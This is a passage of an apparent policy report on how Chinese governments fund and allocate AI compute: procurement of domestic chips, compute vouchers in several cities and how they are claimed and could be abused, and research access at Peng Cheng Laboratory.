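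In May 2026 two official security bodies certified nine domestic AI chips from seven makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Government agencies and central state-owned enterprises use such certificates as a purchasing catalogue. The makers are Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The list includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 but not its newer 950 series. It also omits Cambricon, which another state procurement list had included in December. Makers choose whether to submit a chip, so a chip's absence doesn't prove that it failed a test.

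The next plan may set a quota instead of a ban. The NDRC is drafting a national network of data centres, costing about 2 trillion yuan over five years, in which at least 80% of the technology would be domestic. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report for this. Carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres.

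Local governments have not followed these instructions consistently. Reuters went through more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found over 23 billion yuan of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Local government-backed ventures, universities and regional computing centres are among them. Baptista, in *China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres*, gives details of the largest:

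- Xianyou county in Fujian is looking for partners for a 6.2-billion-yuan centre with H100s.
- A subsidiary of Sinomach, a state-owned engineering group, has a contract on a 3-billion-yuan project in Shaanxi with H100s and H200s.
- A government prospectus in Jilin, dated April 2026, combines H100s with Chinese chips in a 2.26-billion-yuan project. The developer expects to borrow about 80% of the money.
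- A 1.5-billion-yuan development in Inner Mongolia plans 625 H200 servers, or 5,000 chips at the usual eight per server.
- A Gansu company awarded a 1.16-billion-yuan construction contract in July for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia chips.

These five add up to about 14 billion yuan, or 60% of the total, and Reuters did not show that chips had arrived at any of them. The total also includes buildings and power systems. At least two of the projects moved forward months after the reported ban. This may be because the ban does not cover every province, because some of these projects do not count as state-funded under the officials' definition, or because local officials hope to get an exception. An owner who borrows heavily for an Nvidia centre today risks having to redesign it around domestic chips after it is built.

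### Subsidies for domestic chips

In 2024, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a draft policy to subsidise companies that buy domestic GPUs to provide compute services, much like Shanghai's construction grant. The subsidy would be in proportion to the investment, but the draft didn't give the rate or the budget, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. The draft also set a target of self-sufficiency in AI computing infrastructure by 2027. Some cities also offer users a higher voucher rate for domestic compute.

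The electricity discounts that local governments often tie to domestic chips save only a small share of a compute centre's cost. In Zakaria's model, halving the power bill would save about 2.5% of the three-year cost, or $175 million on a site costing roughly $7 billion. A 10% grant like Shanghai's would be worth several times more if it applied to the whole investment.

The electricity discount mostly compensates for the lower efficiency of domestic chips. Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's coming systems to do much less work per watt than Nvidia's. If a domestic chip needs twice as much electricity for the same job, a 50% discount only brings the owner's bill down to what an Nvidia centre would pay at full price.

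### Moving a model from CUDA to a domestic chip

These payments do little to help the customer's engineers make their software run on the new chip. Nearly all AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the libraries built around it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. In its assessment of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI observes that the software determines how much of the hardware developers use.

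Moving a model to a domestic chip usually begins with the framework, the toolkit in which engineers write the model. The most common framework is PyTorch, which breaks a model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and passes each to a routine written for the chip. To run on a domestic chip, PyTorch needs an adapter and a complete set of these routines, called operators. Engineers have to write any operator that is missing and tune any slow one to the chip's memory and arithmetic units. A single slow operator can hold up the whole model. Research teams that wrote their own CUDA routines to make a new method fast have to rewrite them for the new chip.

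The engineers then have to make many cards work together. On Nvidia systems, a library called NCCL exchanges results between cards. Domestic systems use their own version, with different settings and faults. Finally, the team has to run the same job on both systems and trace any difference in the results to its source, because two chips can round numbers slightly differently, and small errors can add up over thousands of training steps until the model learns badly. The team pays rent throughout this work without improving the model.

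A July 2026 essay on the business site Huxiu lists what a company has to know before moving to domestic chips: how long the move will take, who will tune the operators, who bears the loss of speed, and whether the extra development cost exceeds the saving on compute. Suppose a small firm wants to fine-tune a model on 256 cards for 30 days. At the A100 rent of 6.51 yuan per card per hour, that costs 1.2 million yuan. A domestic centre that charged 20% less would save the firm 240,000 yuan, but two engineers working on the move for three months, at 50,000 yuan a month each, would cost 300,000. The firm would lose 60,000 yuan on the first job and gain on the second, when most of the work is done. Domestic chips therefore suit large, regular users better than the small firms and occasional research projects that many subsidies are meant for.

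Moving software to Huawei's chips is getting easier. Huawei (2026) has made all of CANN open source and supports PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for running finished models. But the 950 series has a new internal design, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the software may need major changes for it. A team that has already moved to the 910C may have to redo part of the work.

Small chipmakers are in a worse position. Guo finds that many lack the software tools and support staff that would persuade customers to try their chips. Beijing is trying to share the work of adapting models to different brands of chip through FlagOS, an open-source software stack led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Engineers are meant to adapt a model to FlagOS once, and the stack then handles the differences between chips.

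Beijing municipal government's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*, published in September 2026, lists 45 projects that the city proposes to fund. Companies lead 16 of them, and universities or research institutes lead the other 29. ModelBest, a Beijing start-up, would adapt its MiniCPM models to the FlagOS stack, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary would adapt large models to domestic chips. Several academic projects deal with operators. Beihang University would train a language model to write operators for domestic hardware, and Peking University would use one to check whether two versions of an operator give equivalent results. If these tools worked, they would shorten the slowest part of moving models to domestic chips.

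The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much Beijing is spending on the problem. Some of the money will also go to other problems. At least eight titles, including a model of sleep and a virtual heart, concern biology or medicine and do not mention domestic chips. These projects may help somewhat by using the stack and so testing it, but they won't fill gaps in it.

### Does state demand help domestic chipmakers?

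Advocates of the policy argue that chipmakers need customers before their products are good, because state purchases pay for the next design and engineers learn from faults that only show up in large clusters. According to IDC figures reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000. Nvidia still had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, followed by T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%.

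It is hard to tell how much of this growth state centres caused. IDC lists government agencies, telecom carriers and internet companies as buyers of the chips that are displacing GPUs, and the internet companies would have needed a substitute for Nvidia anyway.

Extra demand now does little to increase Huawei's chip output. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September that the company did not have enough capacity to meet demand in China. All the makers on the May list compete for production at SMIC, whose best stable process is roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres, some generations behind the leading factories. Until SMIC can make more Ascend chips, subsidies mainly affect who gets them, and cards that go to an underused city compute centre are unavailable to developers who need them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy on AI, counts inefficient allocation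 of chips among the policy's wasteful aspects.

Smaller chipmakers probably gain more from state orders, but Guo reports that most centres using their chips are unused, while the fully booked Nvidia and Huawei centres have sold even their planned expansions in advance. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes the same split and blames it partly on incompatible software. Critics are therefore right that some domestic chips put customers off, but this is not true of domestic chips in general. Guo does not give occupancy by brand, and part of the difference may come from location and management, since a county that buys an obscure chip may also be poor at finding tenants.

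Chipmakers also learn very little from idle chips. The case for state demand depends on people using the machines, reporting faults and making the maker fix them. A small chipmaker that sells 1,000 cards to an empty centre earns income but doesn't gain that experience.

Training is the hardest test for domestic chips, and they have been used little for it. RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by June 2025. Some leading Chinese developers seem to have preferred banned American chips. A 2026 study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models which suggest that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei says that tests of its 950DT chip have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. If they do, owners of 950DT centres will benefit, but not for long, because the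 Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, is twice as fast in FP8 and has twice the memory.

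## Setting, claiming and paying a compute voucher

A compute voucher reduces the customer's bill, while grants for domestic chips and refunds of loan interest go to the owner of a centre. In most cities, the voucher is an official promise to refund or deduct part of a rental bill once the customer has shown that it rented the machines and used them for AI. Vouchers are rarely pieces of paper or balances that the customer can spend anywhere. The local government decides what share of the bill it pays, how much any one user may receive and which suppliers qualify.

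### What four local governments offer

Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission announced its current vouchers in July 2025. Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau runs the city's training voucher (*xunli quan*) and publishes new guides for it several times a year. Hangzhou's city government included its vouchers in the same 2024 measures as its interest refund. The development and reform commission of Jiangxi, a poorer inland province, started a scheme only on 6 August 2026. All the rates below are maximums.

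| | Budget for compute vouchers | Share of the rent | Cap per user per year | Who and what qualifies | Preference for domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan | 30% from the city; 100% for up to a year for some young, small firms, with district money | None stated for the 30% rate | Organisations in the city that develop or apply large models or AI agents | None in the voucher |
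| Shenzhen | No separate figure | 50%; 60% for firms less than a year old | 10 million yuan | Firms, universities and research institutes that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year with a registered provider | None |
| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | 30% | 8 million yuan, with exceptions for some model developers | Firms that rent from centres in the city's plan or from its partners | 30% on domestic compute, usually 20% on other compute |
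| Jiangxi | Yearly ceiling, amount not stated | 20% | 1 million yuan | Firms, universities and research institutes that rent AI or supercomputing capacity | None |

The budgets are the hardest column to compare. Shanghai's commission didn't specify a period for its 600 million yuan. It is probably annual, because the city's compute, model and data vouchers add up to 1 billion yuan, and GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives that total as an annual figure. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) reports a programme of 1 billion yuan over four years, or 250 million a year. In Shenzhen, the number of vouchers depends on the bureau's research budget for the year. The head of the city's AI office promised 4.5 billion yuan of AI policy funds for 2025, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券*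 (2025), but that money also has to pay for model vouchers, data vouchers and grants for AI applications.

Hangzhou gives compute vouchers only to firms, so a university laboratory there can't claim one, while Shenzhen and Jiangxi admit universities and institutes on the same terms as companies. Beijing gives its best terms to researchers. Under the 2026 rules of the city's economy and information technology bureau, "new-type research institutions" such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence can recover up to 50% of their rent, capped at 30 million yuan, if they work on subjects such as world models, robots or AI for science. Ordinary firms can recover 10% or 20%, with caps between 300,000 and 5 million yuan.

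Few places use the voucher to steer users towards Chinese chips. Hangzhou does, and so does the city government of Wenzhou, also in Zhejiang, which offers 30% on domestic compute and 10% on the rest, up to 500,000 yuan a year. The extra subsidy may not cover the cost of switching. On a fine-tuning job that costs 1.2 million yuan, Hangzhou's ten extra percentage points are worth 120,000 yuan and Wenzhou's twenty are worth 240,000, while moving the software to a domestic chip could easily cost 300,000 yuan in engineers' time. Firms that have already moved get the extra subsidy without that cost.

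Beijing's bureau instead refuses to pay for equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against. The rule doesn't name a chip, but Nvidia's H200 could fall under it, since officials have discouraged firms from buying it. Shanghai seems relaxed on this point, as its sample forms for 2026 list rentals of Nvidia A100s and H100s alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B.

### What the formula pays

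Ignoring the special cases, the calculation is the same everywhere:

subsidy = the smaller of (rate × contract) and the cap

With Shenzhen's rate of 50% and its cap of 10 million yuan, three contracts come out like this:

| Contract (million yuan) | 50% of contract (million yuan) | Subsidy (million yuan) | User pays (million yuan) | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
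| 100 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A voucher reaches its cap when the contract value equals the cap divided by the subsidy rate. This is 20 million yuan in Shenzhen, about 27 million for domestic compute and 40 million for other compute in Hangzhou, and only 5 million in Jiangxi. Up to that point, the voucher lowers the price of each additional card-hour. After that, the user pays full price for any further card-hours, so the voucher gives no reason to rent more. A Shenzhen developer with a bill of 100 million yuan would receive 10 million, but would probably have rented the same machines without it.

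Some districts use a different formula for young and very small firms. Shanghai's "AI towns", which are clusters of subsidised offices, can give a qualifying firm up to 1 million yuan each in compute, model and data vouchers, which cover the whole cost until they run out. This helps new companies get started, but a firm that pays nothing has little reason to use the machines carefully.

Budgets limit the total as well. If every user claimed the maximum, Hangzhou's 250 million yuan would cover 31 firms. The Beijing E-Town development zone has 100 million yuan a year and pays 30%, up to 20 million yuan per firm, according to its guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Five large firms claiming the maximum could use the zone's whole annual budget.

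Jiangxi adds up the approved claims once a year and lowers the subsidy rate if they exceed the budget. For example, if the budget were 20 million yuan and approved claims at a 20% rate came to 30 million, cutting all claims equally would lower the rate to about 13%. This keeps the province's spending under control, but users can't know the final price of their compute until long after they have paid the bill.

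### How much computing a 20-million-yuan contract buys

At the September 2026 rent for an A100 in the Yangtze River Delta, 6.51 yuan per card-hour, a 20 million yuan contract buys 3.07 million card-hours. Nvidia's H800 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so this is equivalent to about 1 million H800 hours. That is a little over a third of the 2.8 million H800 hours that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer, reported for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024.

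A real contract leads to a similar estimate. In 2025 the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a state research body, rented four servers with eight H200s each from a Beijing company for 74,900 yuan a month per server, or 12.6 yuan per card-hour. At this price, 20 million yuan would buy 1.6 million card-hours, equivalent to 57% of V3's final run, because an H200 has roughly the H800's peak speed. But rents seem to have risen since. The institute paid 4.3 yuan per card-hour for an A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, which was about a third less than the A100's rent a year or so later. If H200 rents have risen in proportion, they are now about 19 yuan per card-hour, and 20 million yuan would again buy roughly 1 million card-hours.

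At these rents, V3's final run would cost 50 to 60 million yuan. Shenzhen would pay 10 million of that, less than a fifth. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, and V3 is now an old model. CAICT considers a 10,000-card cluster necessary for a large foundation model. A month on one comes to 7.2 million card-hours, which would cost about 140 million yuan at 19 yuan an hour, and the voucher would cover 7% of that.

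The voucher helps much more with smaller jobs. It would pay half of a 1.2-million-yuan fine-tuning job and cut the A100's market rent to 3.26 yuan per card-hour, close to what some universities charge their own staff and students. Hangzhou Dianzi University (2026), for example, charges them 3 yuan for an A100 on its supercomputing centre's shared queue. A Shenzhen start-up that spends enough to qualify for the training voucher would therefore pay roughly what some research groups pay their campus computing centres.

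### Shenzhen's procedure

Shenzhen separates the promise of the money from its payment. The user applies for the voucher, and the provider later exchanges it for cash. The steps are as follows:

1. The provider registers with the bureau. The registration guide requires a telecom business licence for data-centre or internet services, a system that logs how much compute each customer uses, and the ability to supply at least 300 PFLOPS, counted in FP16. Registrations from the late-2025 round run until the end of 2026.
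2. The user signs a contract with a registered provider for training a large model, or for inference that tests the results of training. The contract must describe the work and state the price.
3. The user applies online. In the second round of 2025 the window was open from 10 October to 10 November. The application includes audited accounts, a tax certificate, the qualifications of the project leader and two colleagues, and proof that they work full time in Shenzhen.
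4. Officials check the papers, hire an outside party to verify them, publish the proposed list for objections and issue the vouchers. The bureau allows itself 60 working days.
5. The user does the work and pays its own share of the bill.
6. The provider applies to redeem the voucher, with invoices, the record of the user's bank transfers, records of the service and interim results of the training.
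7. After another review, again of up to 60 working days, the bureau pays the provider.

The 300-PFLOPS threshold equals the combined computing power of about 400 Huawei Ascend 910C cards. One 384-card Huawei system would meet it by the company's rounded figure but fall just short if calculated from the chip's listed speed. The bureau's requirement covers what a provider can supply and doesn't mention ownership, so a firm could perhaps qualify with leased machines. The threshold keeps out the smallest resellers, whose records would be the hardest to check.

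The payment depends on the settled cost of the compute. Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (2026) limits it to half of that cost, or 60% for start-ups, and never pays more than the voucher's value. If a firm has a 10-million-yuan voucher for a 20-million-yuan contract but uses only 14 million yuan of compute, the bureau pays 7 million yuan. Vouchers cannot be redeemed after they expire.

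A firm has to sign its contract before it applies for a voucher, and it may already be training when it learns the result. A well-funded company can take that risk, but a start-up that can only afford the run with the voucher may not dare to sign, even though the policy is meant to help firms like it.

### Related parties, agents and double funding

To prevent sham rentals, Shenzhen bars any link by investment, ownership or administration between the provider and the user, and no organisation may hold a voucher while registered as a provider. Without these rules, two companies under the same owner could easily profit from a 50% subsidy. Company A could sign a contract to rent 20 million yuan of compute from its sister company B and pay half the price, and the city would pay B the other 10 million. The owner would keep A's payment and gain the city's.

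Beijing's bureau defines the link more exactly. There can be no direct or indirect shareholding between the two companies. They may not share directors or senior managers, or agree to split profits or risks, and neither may be subordinate to the other. This could also exclude innocent cases, because large cloud companies invest in many AI start-ups. In Beijing, a start-up in which Alibaba held even 1% could not claim for renting from Alibaba Cloud.

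Shenzhen's ban on agents deals with a different abuse. An industry of consultants in China writes applications for government grants, often for a share of the money. The Shenzhen bureau rejects any application that comes through one and expects the project leader to file in person. It warns that it charges no fees and has never authorised anyone to collect them. Its *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), a checklist for the first review, has seven points, and the last of them is that no agent was involved. (A firm that quietly pays a consultant to draft the text and then files it itself would be hard to catch.)

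Cities also try to prevent firms from collecting several subsidies for the same bill. Beijing caps total public money for a contract, from the state, the city and the district, at 50% of the approved cost. Shanghai excludes projects that have other city funding, but not those with district money. Shenzhen rejects an application if the project has already received other public funds worth more than half of the contract. Read literally, this rule would let a firm with a 40% grant from its district add a 50% voucher and pay only a tenth of the rent. Officials may well count the voucher towards the limit, but the guide doesn't make this clear.

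Hangzhou's 2024 measures rule out duplicate payments under the city's policies. A year later, the city was advertising a combined subsidy of up to 60%, twice its own maximum rate of 30%. The other half presumably comes from the districts, which have their own schemes.

### Shanghai and Hangzhou make claiming easier

Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2026) offers users two routes. A firm can claim for itself by uploading contracts, invoices, bank receipts and an accountant's report, which the district checks first. Or the company that rents out the machines can claim on its customers' behalf through the city's compute-scheduling platform. Shenzhen forbids agents from doing this, but the Shanghai provider is a party to the contract and the platform records the sale. GMT8 Press reports that firms on the platform can use compute first and pay later, with 140 EFLOPS of mixed hardware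 to choose from.

There are exceptions for firms in special locations. Companies in the city's large-model incubator must submit their own applications, with a letter from the incubator's operating company. The letter certifies that the firm is developing well and recommends what percentage of its rent the city should pay. The incubator therefore makes much of the decision on the highest rates, and it has an interest in keeping its tenants.

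Shanghai planned four rounds of claims in 2026, the first in May. For each claim, a firm lists its training jobs with the model, the number of cards, and the start and end times to the second. Inspectors can ask for the original log files and look up any entry. In the commission's worked example, a firm rents 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days, and five jobs take up 10,190 of them, a usage rate of 88%. This rate measures only how long jobs occupied the cards, so a badly written program that leaves them waiting for data half the time would score just as well.

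The Binjiang district of Hangzhou has done away with the claim altogether. In March 2026 it set up a "Token zone" with Alibaba Cloud, aimed at one-person companies and other tiny firms. The district pays 60% of their costs, and the money arrives as credit in the firm's Alibaba Cloud account without an application. Meng, Xiao and Tu (2026), in *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*, a report in the city's own daily newspaper, describe two of the first recipients:

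- Qiwan Zhichuang, a team of eight, makes software that turns a short instruction into a finished video. Compute is almost 90% of its running costs, so a 60% subsidy on all of it would cut the total by more than half.
- Shenru Yunjing sells a program that drafts tender documents. It spends some tens of thousands of yuan a month on compute, and in October it received its first credit, a little over 20,000 yuan. This is about what 60% of a 35,000-yuan bill comes to.

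Shenru Yunjing would be too small for Shenzhen's training voucher, because 35,000 yuan a month comes to 420,000 a year, below the minimum. The newspaper chose two founders who are satisfied customers, and their experience doesn't show how many firms in the district get the credit or how much it costs.

Automatic credit is also safer in one respect, because the cloud company's meter replaces the contract and the invoice. However, the user depends on one supplier. Firms asked for more models to choose from, and the district now plans to add others. The money also goes to a private cloud business, so this kind of voucher doesn't increase the use of state compute centres.

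Beijing has similar experiments. For open-source projects, the city's bureau lets cloud and software platforms submit the usage data, so developers do not have to apply. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town (2026) opened a platform that uses JD Cloud's technology to deduct up to 65% from the price of a model the moment a firm uses it. The platform checks the firm's credit record through a connected database.

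### From renting chips to using models

Both of the new automatic schemes pay for the use of finished models, which few of the early vouchers did. A firm that uses a model through an application programming interface (API) sends its requests to the developer's servers and pays by the token. In a private deployment, the firm has someone else's model installed on machines it controls, often to keep its data in-house. Cities now subsidise both through what they call model vouchers or token vouchers.

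By 2025, Shenzhen had raised its support for training models and cut the subsidy rate for buying model services. The 2024 training voucher covered 50% of either chip rental or model services, including API calls and private deployment, up to 3 million yuan, or 2 million for larger companies. By 2025 the cap was 10 million yuan and the voucher covered only compute rental. Model services moved to a separate voucher under the city's industry and information technology bureau, which pays up to 30%, normally no more than 1 million yuan per firm and never more than 2 million. The bureau pays the user, not the provider.

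Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for model users and pays up to 50% of a contract, capped at 5 million yuan, compared with 30% for chip rental. Wenzhou covers up to 30%. Langfang, a city between Beijing and Tianjin, published a draft in September 2026 with 10 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 4 million for token vouchers, according to SMM (2026). Its token vouchers would give up to 1 million yuan to the platforms that sell tokens rather than to users, which makes them closer to a supply-side subsidy.

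Local governments are shifting to token vouchers because most companies will never train a model, while the use of existing ones is growing very fast. Chinese models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, about 40% more than three months earlier, according to *Outlook*, a weekly magazine of the state news agency Xinhua. A city government that wants to show results will find many more firms ready to use a model than to build one. Token vouchers bring income to model developers, who may spend it on research, but they do not help a laboratory that needs accelerator cards for an experiment.

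Of the two kinds of model service, officials can also check API calls more easily than private deployments. Every API call leaves a token count on the seller's system. A private deployment leaves much less of a record, and Shanghai accepts a signed acceptance form as proof, so a private deployment contract would be easier to fake.

### How a scheme can fail

No case of fraud with compute vouchers seems to have been publicly documented so far, but this is limited reassurance because the schemes are young and Chinese audit reports appear with a delay. The nearest parallel is the national subsidy for trading in old consumer goods. Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China’s Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) reports that ten provincial-level regions had published their yearly audits by early August 2025, and that auditors had found widespread misuse and millions of yuan in improper claims. The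 trade-in subsidy involves many thousands of small buyers and shops, which are harder to monitor than a few hundred compute contracts, but one false compute contract can be worth 10 million yuan.

Two unrelated companies could still cheat together by overstating the rent. If the true rent is 10 million yuan, they could write 20 million into the contract. The user and the city would each pay 10 million, and the provider would secretly return the user's money, leaving the user with free compute. The logs would be genuine, since the work really took place. An inflated price would reveal the fraud, so Beijing's bureau asks for the unit price and requires it to match the market. But rents for the same chip vary widely between cities and from month to month, so a moderate markup would be hard to prove.

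A subsidised user could also resell its compute. The Shenzhen institute's rental contract expressly allows it to pass the machines on to third parties, and such clauses are probably common. A firm that rents at half price could undercut other suppliers. Shanghai makes applicants sign a promise to use all the compute they rent for their own models, and inspectors can compare the list of training jobs with the firm's actual products.

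Slow payment is a more ordinary failure. E-Town officials named slow subsidies and cumbersome applications among the problems that the zone's new platform was meant to solve. For machines used between July and December 2025, firms could apply for E-Town's compute voucher only from 18 to 31 March 2026, according to the zone's guide for that period (2026), so a firm that paid its rent in July had to wait about eight months to apply.

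In Shenzhen, the provider has to wait for the voucher money. The third redemption round of 2025 covered work completed by 30 September. A provider that finished a job the next day probably had to wait for the round that opened in March 2026, and because the review can take 60 working days, the money could arrive as late as July. On a 10-million-yuan voucher, nine months of interest at 3.5% is about 260,000 yuan, or 1.3% of a 20-million-yuan contract. A large cloud company can easily absorb this, but a small provider may run out of cash, and a sensible one will raise its prices for voucher customers. The bureau also allows only one redemption per contract, so a voucher for a year-long contract can't be redeemed until the year is over.

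Minimum spending requirements shut out small users. At the September 2026 rent, a university group that used one server with eight A100s for a full year would spend 450,000 yuan and get nothing from Shenzhen, where the threshold is 500,000. Jiangxi's threshold is a subsidy of 10,000 yuan, which corresponds to a bill of 50,000. One of Beijing's four tracks requires a contract of at least 20 million yuan. Smaller firms can try the tracks for open-source projects or newly registered models, but these are capped at 1 million and 300,000 yuan respectively.

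Thresholds also encourage firms to rent more compute than they need. A Shenzhen firm that needs 300,000 yuan of compute would pay the full 300,000 if it rented only that much. If it rented 500,000 yuan's worth and got the voucher, it would pay 250,000 and the city would pay the other 250,000. Beijing's higher threshold creates the same incentive, since a firm that needs 19 million yuan of compute could save 3 million by signing for 20 million. A register of contracts would quickly reveal this, because an unusual number would be just above the threshold.

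Cities also use vouchers to compete for AI companies. *Outlook* reporters who toured the Yangtze River Delta in spring 2026 found officials raising their offers for fear of falling behind neighbouring cities. One manufacturing city with little need for compute copied the policy and could not give away all its vouchers. Some firms open a branch just for the subsidy, and an official told the magazine that, in the rush for investment, it is hard to judge whether such a firm will contribute anything. To try to filter out these firms, Shenzhen requires proof of full-time work in the city, and Shanghai asks whether core staff pay tax there.

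Part of this competition moves companies between cities without adding any research. Qiwan Zhichuang came to Binjiang from Shanghai in August 2026, after comparing several cities. It is hard to tell how often the vouchers decide such a move. Yao Feng, a vice-president of a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai, told *Outlook* that firms need a good environment and opportunities more than compute policies. Several other companies said much the same, though a firm that has just received a subsidy has some reason to play down its importance.

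The voucher budgets leave out part of the cost of the bidding. The head of a local state-owned company told the magazine that the government wanted cheaper compute to attract firms, and that the company had to supply it because private operators refused. The subsidy goes only to users, and the company's centre earns enough to cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its machines.

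## Allocating compute to universities and state laboratories

A voucher covers only part of the cost of renting compute, so it does little for a research group that has no money for the rest. Such a group can instead use its university's machines, ask a public platform for free time, or charge the rent to a research grant. A typical academic project needs only a few accelerator cards, and the public machines can now serve many projects of that size, though it is hard to find out who uses them.

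### Who applies and what they owe in return

| Route | Who applies | Who decides | What is free | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine the university or laboratory owns | Staff and students, sometimes outsiders | The owner | A trial period, or time at a low internal price | Usually no set result |
| Time from the National Supercomputing Internet | Anyone who registers; teams for larger amounts | The platform | 200 card-hours; up to 1,000 cards for a team | Nothing for the hours; examples of AI work for the cards |
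| Rent paid from a grant | The project leader | The funder's reviewers | The grant pays the bill | The research promised in the application |
| A voucher | The university or institute, where the scheme admits it | A city or provincial bureau | 20% in Jiangxi, 50% in Shenzhen | A contract, invoices and usage records |
| The Moore Threads fund | A senior academic with a team of at least three | A panel of experts | Cash, equipment and software | Work on the supplied platform and a share of the intellectual property |

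*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median accepted paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, used four GPUs. The median project in its survey of authors lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running day and night for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours. At the September 2026 rent for an A100, this would cost 77,000 yuan, which a modest grant could cover. A university in Shenzhen would have to combine about seven such projects in one contract to reach the minimum bill that qualifies for the city's training voucher.

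Grants also pay for chips that a laboratory keeps. C4ADS, a US research organisation that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips under these contracts, enough for seven ordinary servers. They paid 11.9 million yuan, or about $30,000 a chip, which is close to what Chinese companies were paying for an H200. The true number of chips is probably higher, because C4ADS found that buyers often hid them inside large orders for many products.

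Bloomberg found procurement records in which the cybersecurity schools of Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University sought to lease Nvidia H200 chips. The US Commerce Department has blacklisted both universities for their military work. The records show that some researchers with access to grants still prefer Nvidia chips, even though the state offers them domestic ones for little or nothing.

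### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The best-known of the state machines, Cloud Brain II, belongs to Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018. It has 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips, according to *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides from about 2021 by the laboratory's director, Gao Wen. Each chip has a peak speed of 256 trillion FP16 operations a second, for a total of just over 1 EFLOPS. Matching that speed now would take only about 1,400 of the newer Ascend 910C cards.

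The machine was fast for its time. In the June 2021 round of MLPerf, an industry speed test, 1,024 of its Ascend chips trained an image-recognition model in 0.65 minutes, while the same number of Nvidia A100s took 0.58. The Ascends had 18% less peak speed but needed only 12% more time, so the laboratory used its chips at least as efficiently as Nvidia's users did. Because the test is short and standard, engineers can tune for it, and the result does not show how well the machine would run an unfamiliar research program.

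Gao presented Cloud Brain II as a service for the whole AI community, especially for basic research in the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area and for Shenzhen's own AI projects. Outsiders could get time on it by entering a contest. One national software competition had more than 80 PFLOPS, or 8% of the machine, for over 5,000 contestants, which is about 16 people per chip.

They could also earn computing time by doing work the laboratory wanted. In 2021 it ran development camps, with housing and office space, where teams moved existing models to MindSpore, Huawei's equivalent of PyTorch. A team could leave once its model had passed inspection. Teams at three camps converted more than 70 models, over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's public library. Participants used the chips for free, and Huawei got software that made the chips easier to sell.

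Users who needed government data worked under tighter rules. Cities could store their records at the laboratory. Researchers wrote and debugged their programs on samples, then submitted them to run on the full data. Reviewers checked the output before releasing it, so researchers received a trained model or a statistic but never saw the records.

Cloud Brain also helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. There is a case for giving these well-funded companies access, because both could test domestic chips at a scale that few university groups could manage, but their use left fewer card-hours for those groups.

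The best-documented project on the machine is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. In FP16 the parameters alone take up 400 GB, far more than one chip can hold, so the engineers put successive layers on different groups of chips and divided the large multiplications within each layer among the chips of a group. According to the technical paper, *PanGu-α* (2021), training began on 2,048 chips. Halfway through, after 130,000 steps, the team cut this to 1,024 so that other experiments could use the rest.

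The laboratory's flagship model, PanGu-α, never trained on more than half of the machine, and for half of its steps it had only a quarter. Its error was still falling when training stopped, and the team called it under-trained. Gao emphasises in the slides that the laboratory released the model with its code and training text, while OpenAI's slightly smaller GPT-3 was available only through a paid service.

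The laboratory's recent models are much smaller. PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B, from December 2025, has 2 billion parameters, a hundredth of PanGu-α's. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) compares it with other small models on 15 tests:

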